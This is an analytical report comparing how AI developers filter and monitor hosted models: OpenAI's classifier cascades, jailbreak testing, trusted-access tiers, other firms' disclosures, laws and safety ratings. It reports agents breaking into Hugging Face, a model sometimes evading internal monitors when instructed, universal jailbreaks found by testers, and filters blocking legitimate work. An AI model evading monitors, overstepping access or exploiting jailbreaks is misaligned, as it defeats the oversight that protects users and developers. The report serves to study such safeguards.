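GPT-5 also had biology safeguards, and in September 2025 OpenAI applied the safeguards from GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent to GPT-5-Codex, a version for programming. OpenAI then added cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), from February, describes this as the first launch that the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for users of its coding tool Codex, classifiers checked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI was therefore using this kind of fallback four months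 before Anthropic launched Fable 5 with it. In March, OpenAI extended the cyber safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them, in both ChatGPT and the API.

### How the two stages and the activation classifiers work

GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that scans every conversation with these models.

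It has the same two stages as Astra's. The fast topical classifier looks only at the subject, so it should flag a student's virology homework along with a request for a weapon. The second stage is a safety reasoner, a language model trained to work through a policy, which judges the answer against the threat taxonomy and can block it. (OpenAI compares it to gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model it has published.)

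The reasoner enforces stricter limits than the main model has learned. For users without special access, the monitor also restricts help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, scaling up a restricted process or chaining several software flaws into one attack.

As in Anthropic's cascades, the second stage sees only what the first passes on. If R₁ is the share of harmful items that the first stage passes on, and R₂ is the share of those that the reasoner then catches,

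overall recall = R₁ × R₂.

Two stages that each catch 90% would together catch 81%, so it makes sense for the first stage to err toward passing on too much. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began running two kinds of topical classifier together on Sol and Terra: an updated version of the older one and a new one that reads the model's activations. If any classifier flags a message, the message goes to the reasoner. An extra classifier can only raise R₁, but it gives the second stage more work.

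On Sol and Terra, as on Astra, activation classifiers can also pause an answer midway while another check determines whether it is harmful. A false alarm causes only a short wait, so OpenAI can make the trigger sensitive. The company uses this pause only for "higher risk use cases", which it does not list. It has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ.

Two of the three GPT-5.6 models have activation classifiers. The third, Luna, has only the two-stage monitor. The same is presumably true of GPT-6 Luna, since OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 namesakes.

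### What the monitor catches

For the two stages together, OpenAI reports the following recall on GPT-5.6.

| Domain | Prompt | Generated answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The monitor missed about one in twenty biology cases and one in five cyber cases. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard by combining borderline examples from real traffic, cases from its investigators, and synthetic cases, so these rates do not describe everyday use.

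If "overall" means that the monitor flagged either the prompt or the answer, the two checks together catch 80.6% of the cyber cases, less than one point more than the answer check alone. Two independent checks with the recall rates in that row would catch about 95%, which suggests that the two checks mostly miss the same cases. In biology, checking the prompt as well adds about five points.

The card doesn't report the monitor's precision. The best-known figure from the launch is that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the extra blocks were correct. It also gives no starting rate, so the share of requests blocked could have risen from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, or from one in 1,000 to one in 100. OpenAI calls the setting conservative and expects it to get in the way of some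 harmless users.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI similarly warned users that the checks might stop legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Searching for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI's safety argument depends on attackers needing many successful steps. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI reasons that if each exchange requires its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort grows exponentially. A universal jailbreak would remove most of that protection, as it would for Anthropic's weapons classifiers.

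OpenAI used over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, on automated attacks to look for such jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with and without its real-time blocking. Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks normally and 83.0% under the jailbreak with blocking off, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added further protections.

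The drop from 83.0% to 10.0% is a more useful measure of the safeguards than the GPU-hours, which reflect effort. The final zero applies to one attack the engineers already knew about. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its pre-launch testing, often within hours, and some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it was shown, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

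Unlike a real attacker, these testers could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) and the exact policy, and they saw the classifiers' labels in real time. Their hours are therefore not comparable to the 1,000 hours of bounty hunting on Fable 5. Still, the result is a strong reason not to take "over 700,000 GPU-hours" as a sign that few universal jailbreaks remained.

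OpenAI reports using about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of Astra's automated testing, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. This testing found new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

### Astra's refusals are a separate measurement

The figure OpenAI publicized most for Astra is the main model's refusal rate on a set of cyber jailbreaks. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company ran this test without its production safeguards, so the improvement came from training, not from classifiers.

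Astra's 8.5% jailbreak success rate and the cyber monitor's 19.4% miss rate on harmful cases can't simply be multiplied to conclude that only about 1.6% of jailbreaks would get past both. The monitor's figure comes from GPT-5.6 and a different set of requests, and a disguise that works on the model may also work on the monitor.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI strengthened the classifiers, while the main model became slightly more permissive about biology. Sol gave safe responses to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, and wrongly refused far fewer harmless ones. With Astra, OpenAI worked more on the model itself and reports a safe-response rate of 99.8% on the same test.

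SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested both models with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. This is the clearest published evidence of the stricter system's drawbacks, though SecureBio counted evasive answers from the model as refusals along with outright blocks. Sol's 66.2% is also far below the 94.8% recall that OpenAI measured for its biology monitor. The test sets differ, and SecureBio may want models to refuse more than OpenAI's policy requires.

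OpenAI also compared how well its safeguards worked in Codex and in dots, the always-on agents it built on Astra and launched in late September. The safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red-teaming in both. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex.

### What happens after a block

With GPT-5.3-Codex, the system automatically moved suspicious traffic to a less capable model. With GPT-5.6, users choose whether to retry a prompt on one, which is easy to do. OpenAI mentions this option only for ChatGPT and Codex, so developers using the API would presumably have to build the retry into their own software.

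One API customer may serve thousands of people through a single account, so suspending the account for one person's misuse would cut off everyone else. OpenAI therefore lets customers attach a safety identifier to each request, which allows it to act against the individual. The identifier is optional, so this protection depends on the customer including it.

### Higher-risk and vetted users

The same request can get a different answer depending on who sends it. Before suspending an account, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, apply stricter blocking, remove its access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or invite the user to apply for trusted access.

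OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it considers higher-risk. The model then declines most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally do. OpenAI gives its monitors more context for these users so that they can catch abuse spread over several conversations. A security researcher whom the classifiers wrongly flag several times could therefore get a less helpful model as well as more blocks. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and points legitimate researchers to its access programs.

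Trusted Access for Biology Research lets vetted organizations receive riskier dual-use answers. The cyber program, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, offers GPT-5.6 Sol "without its system-level cyber guardrails". OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* instead describes safeguards tailored to authorized defensive work. OpenAI's description fits the test results better, since much is still refused.

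In those tests, OpenAI gave both models security tasks with standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue. For writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real, Sol's completion rate rose from 5% to 90% with Blue and Astra's from 2.4% to 92%. The standard safeguards and refusals therefore block nearly all exploit writing by ordinary users, whatever the purpose. For cyber red-teaming, the rate rose from 8% to 66% for Sol and from 7.4% to 76.9% for Astra. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Blue.

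Those Astra results show what Blue can unlock, and most Blue customers do not get it. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed these settings:

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organization also has Red | Reduced refusals |
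| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI has thus reserved reduced refusals on its newest models for the customers it vets most closely. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only businesses can normally get Red. Even after approval, the reduced-refusal setting stays off until an administrator enables it, and users of the Codex app must also switch it on. Customers may not pass it on to their own users, so a product built on the API should still have the standard safeguards even if its maker belongs to Daybreak.

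### Monitors for the model's own actions

OpenAI also watches for harm that no user asked for, such as an agent deleting files or moving private data without permission. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that this misalignment monitoring covers all tool-using work in Astra's public deployment and requires significant computing power. It resembles the company's internal monitoring, which OpenAI tightened after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The classifiers read the agent's chain of thought, its actions and the conversation, and they can pause or end a task. OpenAI warns that damage can occur before they intervene, because they run alongside the agent. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but on the API the task stops. For some Responses API requests, which carry no lasting conversation identifier, the monitor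 can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the task. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and when instructed in tests to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

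## What other developers disclose about filters on their hosted models

By August 2025, Google and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in saying that their best models might help someone make a biological weapon, and all four companies reported adding safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, compares what they published. According to the post, OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave a reasonable outline of a classifier-based plan and decent evidence that it worked. Google also used classifiers, but its report did not specify whether they blocked harmful answers. xAI wrote that it had "deployed filters" against weapons-related abuse but did not explain what the filters were or how well they worked.

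Google and xAI have both published more since then. For most of the other large developers, the clearest descriptions of their filters date from 2024 and 2025.

### Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before publishing any safety documentation for it. A six-page model card followed, and Fortune reported that an AI governance expert found its safety information "meager". Samadi points out in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that Google divided its safety case for Gemini 3 Pro among a model card, a separate safety report and a supplement on methods. A reader may need all three to trace one claim.

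Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has more than 90 pages, including about one on the safeguards that operate while people use the model and about eight on testing them against misuse. The tests include "coverage evaluations" for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, followed by tests of resistance to jailbreaks. "Coverage" appears to mean the range of dangerous requests that the safeguards handle, rather than the share of Google's traffic that they screen.

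When Google released Gemini 4 Argon widely on October 13, Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced its safeguards in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news summary of their post, lists three layers that work against jailbreaks in real time. The first examines the request together with the conversation around it. The second uses internal components to look for dangerous inputs that seem harmless. The third monitors the model's reasoning and can stop a conversation that turns dangerous.

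The internal components are probably activation classifiers, like the probes Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was unclear whether Google's earlier probes blocked anything, but Argon's monitor can interrupt a conversation.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further mitigations. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from the newsletter of Google DeepMind's alignment researchers (gdmalignment, 2026), credits the framework with getting work on mitigations under way well before Google needed them, and gives the probes as an example.

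In Google's internal tests, Argon refuses to write exploits or help build biological weapons, and it blocks more CBRN prompts than earlier models did. As with OpenAI's "ten times more" blocking, the comparison is hard to interpret without a starting rate or a count of false alarms. Punto Informatico also reports that Argon follows malicious instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails 0.7% of the time. That figure measures resistance to prompt injection, not the error rate of a misuse classifier.

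For the first two weeks, Google offered Argon only to cyber defenders in its trusted access programme, Fairwind. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes that access as free of guardrails. This may be an overstatement, since vetted users of OpenAI's similar programme still meet many refusals. Google then opened Argon to paying subscribers in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine, and to programmers through several developer tools. The list of products does not show whether all three layers run the same way in each.

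In *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google announced on November 10 that it had released a newer model for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The Argon tests came before Carbon, so their results may not apply to it.

#### Other filters on Gemini

Google also applies general content filters to Gemini on its cloud platform. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes one that customers cannot configure. It rejects prompts containing prohibited material, usually child sexual abuse material, and returns a code giving the reason. For outputs, Google Cloud describes a default protection layer, independent of the model, meant to prevent it from generating child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text. Customers can adjust other filters, such as those for hate and harassment. Future AGI (2026), a vendor of AI testing tools, notes that these are off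 by default on Gemini 2.5 and later.

Gemini for Google Cloud, Google's assistant for cloud customers, checks both prompts and responses against a list of safety attributes and blocks responses it classifies as harmful, according to Google Cloud documentation from 2025. The AI Agent Index, a public directory of AI agents, lists runtime monitoring and filtering for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that operates software for the user.

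Google (2026) says it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse of its consumer products after launch. These reviews can lead Google to act against an account, but they may happen long after the user has received the answer. Google therefore filters Gemini in several ways, and a customer who switches from one Google product to another may also get different filters.

### xAI

xAI, which now also does business as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported at the time. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed in August. It describes safeguards against requests for help with CBRN or cyber weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The company offered the model in its consumer apps and through an API for businesses.

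xAI also reported that Grok 4 would refuse almost all harmful requests even without the filters. It put the rate of harmful answers at zero by default and 1% under a jailbreak. The AI Lab Watch post found these claims dubious because the model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. It allowed that xAI might have intended its safeguards to be narrow, as Anthropic did when it let its weapons classifiers pass facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Without a published definition of what the filter should block, outsiders cannot tell a narrow rule from a failure.

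Later model cards gave more detail about the filters. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) describes two protections on the API, of which only the first counts as a classifier: input filters and fixed instructions that restate the safety policy to the model.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) lists biological weapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material as the targets of the input filters. xAI trained the filters on synthetic and production data and used Grok to generate attacks on them. The filters reject requests, so they are blocking classifiers.

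xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, reports that the input filter refuses "almost all direct requests" about restricted biology and chemistry. The word "direct" matters, because a person looking for weapons help would probably disguise the request after the first refusal. At that time, xAI was still only exploring real-time monitoring, which OpenAI already had.

#### Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) describes several layers of protection. The company trains the model to refuse and gives it further instructions in the system prompt. "On some deployment surfaces", it adds input and topical filters for child sexual abuse material, self-harm, and biological and chemical weapons, along with safeguards specific to cyberattacks.

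SpaceXAI does not say which surfaces had the filters. At launch, people could reach Grok 4.6 through the company's API, its coding agent, the Cursor programming tool, add-ins for Microsoft Office, and outside services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to many companies' models. The consumer apps were to follow.

SpaceXAI also differs from Anthropic on fallback, promising never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". In a separate news post, it argues that a model that refuses routine biology can slow the detection of disease outbreaks, and it considers this risk as serious as that of helping a malicious user. The company therefore has reason to set a high threshold for blocking.

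The card gives many results for the safeguards as a whole but none for the filters alone. In a collection of openly and covertly harmful requests, Grok 4.6 complied with 0.93%. If the model and the filter fail independently,

compliance of the whole system = compliance of the model × share the filter misses.

The published result could come from a model that complies with 0.93% of the requests and a filter that catches nothing, or from a model that complies with 9.3% and a filter that catches nine in ten of those. The card therefore doesn't show how much the filter helps.

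Other results in the card are mixed. Compliance under a set of standard jailbreaks fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04% for Grok 4.6, but compliance on StrongREJECT, a public set of forbidden questions, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Grok 4.6 refused all the dangerous prompts in SpaceXAI's own biology and chemistry tests, but the card doesn't give the number of prompts, and a perfect score on a small test would mean little.

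SpaceXAI also compared its model with competitors on an internal set of hacking tasks, with each company's standard safeguards on. Grok 4.6 refused none of the harmless requests and complied with 6.9% of the harmful and dual-use ones, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SpaceXAI decided which requests a model should refuse, so a competitor that deliberately permits more dual-use security work would score worse even if its classifiers worked as intended. The company corrected its results on this test five days after publishing the card.

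LatchBio, a biology software company, rated Grok 4.6 the best model it had tested at refusing disguised dangerous requests while completing routine research tasks. It attributes this mainly to the model's own intelligence rather than to input classifiers or system flags, "unlike other models we have assessed". Classifiers may still have been running, but they did not cause most of the refusals LatchBio saw.

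LatchBio also found that the version of Grok 4.6 then in service did much better than versions it had tested earlier, so a customer who used "Grok 4.6" throughout would have had different safeguards at different times. These results do not apply to Grok's image generation, because Grok 4.6 produces only text.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere

When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it said that its consumer assistant, Meta AI, ran classifiers on users' prompts and on the model's answers before users saw them. Meta has since released Muse Spark, and Samadi places that model's safety report among the newer kind, with explicit thresholds, scorecards and outside evaluations. Those features help readers judge whether Meta had good grounds for releasing the model, but not which classifiers Meta AI runs now. The 2024 description may be out of date.

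Microsoft's Copilot products run on models from OpenAI and other developers, so Microsoft can add its own filters to any the developer supplies. Its 2025 documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, describes classifiers that check both prompts and responses for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A classifier trained on these general content moderation categories would not necessarily recognize a dangerous laboratory protocol written in neutral scientific language.

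Amazon described separate input and output moderation models in its December 2024 technical report on Nova, its family of AI models. The input model checks for malicious or illegal material and for attempts to get around the main model's training, and the output model checks the main model's answer. Amazon, too, values moderation models because they are quicker to update than the main model.

Mistral, a French developer, disclosed its filter when it began selling it as a moderation endpoint in November 2024, saying that the same service moderated Le Chat, its consumer assistant. The service scored text in nine categories, including hate, violence and self-harm. It also flagged medical, legal and financial advice, which a bank might want to block but a general chatbot would usually allow. Le Chat therefore did not necessarily block every category the service could flag.

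Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, offers "safety modes" on its API. The customer picks a mode, which determines the safety instruction Cohere inserts into the prompt. On some models, the customer can turn the instruction off. The instruction changes how the main model behaves, but it is not a safety classifier, because no second model scores the content. Cohere may also run classifiers, but its safety modes are not evidence either way.

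### Chinese apps and downloadable models

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu offer models through their own services and publish the weights of many of them. The filters in these services can be easy to notice. In early 2025, users who asked DeepSeek's app about some politically sensitive subjects saw an answer begin to appear, then saw it replaced by a message that the subject was beyond the app's scope.

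This behavior suggests that an output classifier was checking the answer while the model was writing it. A model trained to refuse would normally have declined at the start.

Someone who downloads the same model does not get this filter, because the classifier, the stock refusal and the code that erases the answer remain on the company's servers. The company has reason to run them there because of China's rules on public chatbots.

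A downloaded model can still avoid political subjects, because its refusal training is in the weights. Researchers can locate a restriction by comparing the downloaded model with the maker's app. If only the app refuses a question, something in the app is probably responsible, but if both refuse, the restriction is probably part of the model's training. The comparison works only if the two versions match, because the app may use a newer model or give it extra instructions.

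An American cloud company can also host a Chinese model and add its own classifier, so people using the same weights may encounter a Chinese filter, an American filter or none.

The four companies' API documentation confirms that they filter API traffic as well as their apps. In 2025, DeepSeek's documentation listed a code for answers that a content filter had cut off. Alibaba's cloud service had error messages for inappropriate content in the input or output, Moonshot had one for unsafe or sensitive content in either, and Zhipu had a code for answers that a safety review had intercepted. These codes are good evidence of blocking classifiers, since companies document them so that programmers know what their software will receive. The codes show little about which subjects trigger a block and nothing about how often the filters are wrong.

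### The record by developer

Each row gives the date of the description it is based on. "Where offered" lists where people can use the model or service, but the filters may not run in all of those places. A dash means the point is unsettled, not that the company has published nothing.

| Developer and date | Harms covered | What the classifier reads | Where offered | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
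| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 (Nov. 2026) | Biology, chemistry, cyber, distillation | Input and output | Apps, API, cloud platforms | Attack tests and some refusal rates, mostly for earlier models |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 (July–Nov. 2026) | Biology, chemistry, cyber | Input and output | ChatGPT, Codex, API | Recall for GPT-5.6 |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (Oct. 2026) | Cyber, CBRN | Input with context, internal signals, reasoning | Gemini app, Search, developer tools | Safeguard tests for cyber and CBRN |
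| xAI, Grok 4.6 (Aug. 2026) | Child sexual abuse material, self-harm, biological and chemical weapons, cyber | Input; other filters described only as "topical" | API, coding tools, Office add-ins, outside services | For all safeguards together; not disclosed for filters alone |
| Meta, Meta AI (Apr. 2024) | Violations of Meta's guidelines | Input and output | Meta AI | — |
| Microsoft, 365 Copilot (2025) | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Input and output | Workplace apps | — |
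| Amazon, Nova (Dec. 2024) | Malicious or illegal material, jailbreaks | Input and output | Amazon Bedrock | — |
| Mistral (Nov. 2024) | Nine categories, including hate and self-harm | Single texts or conversations | Le Chat, moderation endpoint | — |
| Cohere (2025) | — | — | API | — |
| DeepSeek (2025) | Political subjects in the app; others — | Output | App, API | — |
| Alibaba (2025) | "Inappropriate" content | Input and output | Cloud API | — |
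| Moonshot (2025) | Unsafe or sensitive content | Input and output | API | — |
| Zhipu (2025) | Sensitive content | Output; input — | API | — |

### Why disclosure seldom establishes coverage

A company's own account is fairly good evidence that a classifier exists, because employees know what they have built and customers can check some of the claims, such as those about error codes in the Chinese APIs. Coverage is harder to establish because it requires knowing what share of all requests to a model the classifier checks. OpenAI gave a figure of 100% for ChatGPT agent, but Google's "user-facing instances" and SpaceXAI's "some deployment surfaces" could describe almost any share above zero.

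Suppose a developer receives 60% of its traffic through a consumer app, 30% through its API and 10% through partners, and runs a classifier only in the app. If the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests there, and such requests are equally common in every channel, it catches 57% overall. An attacker who knows about the gap will use the API, where the classifier catches none. The developer could truthfully publish the 95% figure, but readers could not calculate the overall rate or the API rate from it.

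Even a complete description of a safeguard may not show whether it is on. The AI Lab Watch post said that some companies' protections seemed adequate "if enabled", but that it was unclear whether they were always on. A system card can also go out of date. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier two months after launch, and LatchBio saw Grok 4.6 change under the same name.

A developer that publishes nothing about its filters may still have a good one. It may be keeping the details private so that attackers cannot study the filter, or it may have described the filter only to business customers.

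## What laws require and what outside ratings of developers found

Laws could fill some of the gaps in voluntary disclosure by requiring developers to use classifiers or to describe the ones they run. European and American rules for the most capable models mainly require disclosure. China's rules for public chatbots come closest to requiring classifiers.

| Rule | What it requires on classifiers | Who must comply | Timing |
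|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Lists input and output filtering as one example of a mitigation | Signatories with the most capable models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Requires a public framework covering mitigations; names no classifier | Large frontier developers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California, with more detail | Large frontier developers | January 2027 |
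| Illinois SB 315 | Same, plus independent audits | Large frontier developers | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Requires steps against illegal content; leaves the method open | Some chatbots, depending on their features | Illegal-content duties since March 2025 |
| China's rules on AI-generated content | Require review of inputs and outputs | Services open to the public in mainland China | 2023 |

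### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. A company can meet those duties by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires "appropriate" safety mitigations that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. One of its eight examples is "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs". Others are refusal training, limiting access to vetted users, and offering safety tools to other companies, which seems to cover publishing a guard model. A signatory could therefore comply without a classifier if its other safeguards were robust enough.

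The chapter is stricter about disclosure. For each model, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report describing every safety mitigation and its limitations, normally by the time they release the model. The report must also explain how mitigations differ between versions of the model, presumably including Fable and Mythos in Anthropic's case. Companies can send the report through a secure channel instead of publishing it, so the AI Office may know things about classifier coverage that the public does not.

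The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, a year after the duties began. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, so the chapter does not cover most businesses that sell AI products.

### Three American state laws

The main part of SB 53, *California Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires each large developer to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer applies mitigations for catastrophic risks and uses third parties to assess whether those mitigations work. The law also requires the developer to follow its framework and forbids materially false statements about its compliance.

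A developer that promises to use a classifier can therefore become legally obliged to do so. If a developer commits in its framework to blocking weapons requests on all its traffic, leaving the classifier off one API would probably break the law, but if it promises only "appropriate safeguards", the same gap might be legal. This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, and their frameworks already tend to be vague about monitoring. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it can redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

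New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the act, requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, enforcement starts in January 2027.

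Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The audit and framework duties begin in January 2028, according to another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor with access to a developer's systems could check whether a promised classifier is running, but would have little to check if the developer's framework were vague.

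The state laws also don't cover much of what classifiers do. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under New York's definition, the model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Hate speech, sexual content and self-harm generally fall outside this definition. Help for a human hacker who stays in charge of the attack apparently does too, although most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber classifiers are meant to stop it.

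New York requires developers to report an incident when it causes harm, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. It does not require them to report every universal jailbreak they discover.

Most companies that sell AI products have no duties under the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only builds on another developer's model, for instance through an API, does not count as a frontier developer. A startup whose chatbot runs on someone else's model can therefore leave out its own classifier without breaking this law.

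### The UK and China

The UK's Online Safety Act, which predates most chatbot regulation, covers some chatbots but not others. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another or if it searches several websites or databases. A private chatbot that does neither could fall outside the act, and in February 2026 the government said it would close that gap. Covered services must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. An output classifier is an obvious way to do this, but the act does not require one.

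China goes further, with rules on "deep synthesis" that have required providers since January 2023 to review both user inputs and system outputs, by technical or manual means. These rules cover AI-generated text as well as images and audio. Separate measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it and to correct the model. A security standard issued in 2024 calls for checking users' inputs with methods such as keyword lists and classification models. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators have used it in deciding whether a public chatbot can launch.

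These rules make it likely that most public chatbots in mainland China screen inputs and outputs in some way, which is consistent with the error codes in the four Chinese companies' documentation. Keyword lists could do some of this screening, so not every provider necessarily runs a classifier. The rules cover only public services, so they don't require someone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it privately to screen anything.

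The Chinese rules focus on illegal and politically sensitive content. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists no binding national rule on mitigating severe risks such as weapons, only a voluntary risk-management standard and policy guidance. A Chinese chatbot can therefore have the legally required filter for political speech without having a classifier for biological misuse.

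### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published this edition of the Index in July 2026. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and risk assessment. Staff gathered public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

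None of the indicators measures classifiers alone. The closest, "risk treatment", covers safeguards against misuse, controls on access to the model, and evidence that the protections work. For xAI, the evidence includes input and output filters, but the Future of Life Institute notes that xAI's framework does not specify what triggers them or how the company evaluates them against its risk thresholds. Meta's framework mentions classifiers as one of several possible safeguards against cyberattacks.

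The Index also includes results from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, on expert-level virology questions that specialists thought a model should refuse. The table shows the share of questions refused, converted from the published failure rates, next to three of the grades.

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
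| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B− | 57.7% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | 16.0% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 0.5% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D− | — |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D− | C− | 1.6% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− | 0.5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | 0% |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0% |

xAI got a failing grade overall, yet its model refused almost as many of these questions as Anthropic's. The overall grade is therefore a poor guide to how a company handles dangerous requests.

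The virology figures are also hard to interpret, because they do not separate the model's own refusals from blocks by a classifier. OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5.5, released well after the company began putting biology safeguards on its main models. The test may have bypassed OpenAI's classifier, the classifier may have allowed these questions, or the scoring may not have counted a block as a refusal. The specialists may also have wanted stricter limits than OpenAI's policy sets.

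These results and the rest of the evidence are already out of date. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, six days before Anthropic launched Fable 5 with much broader classifiers. GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 4 Argon came out after that.

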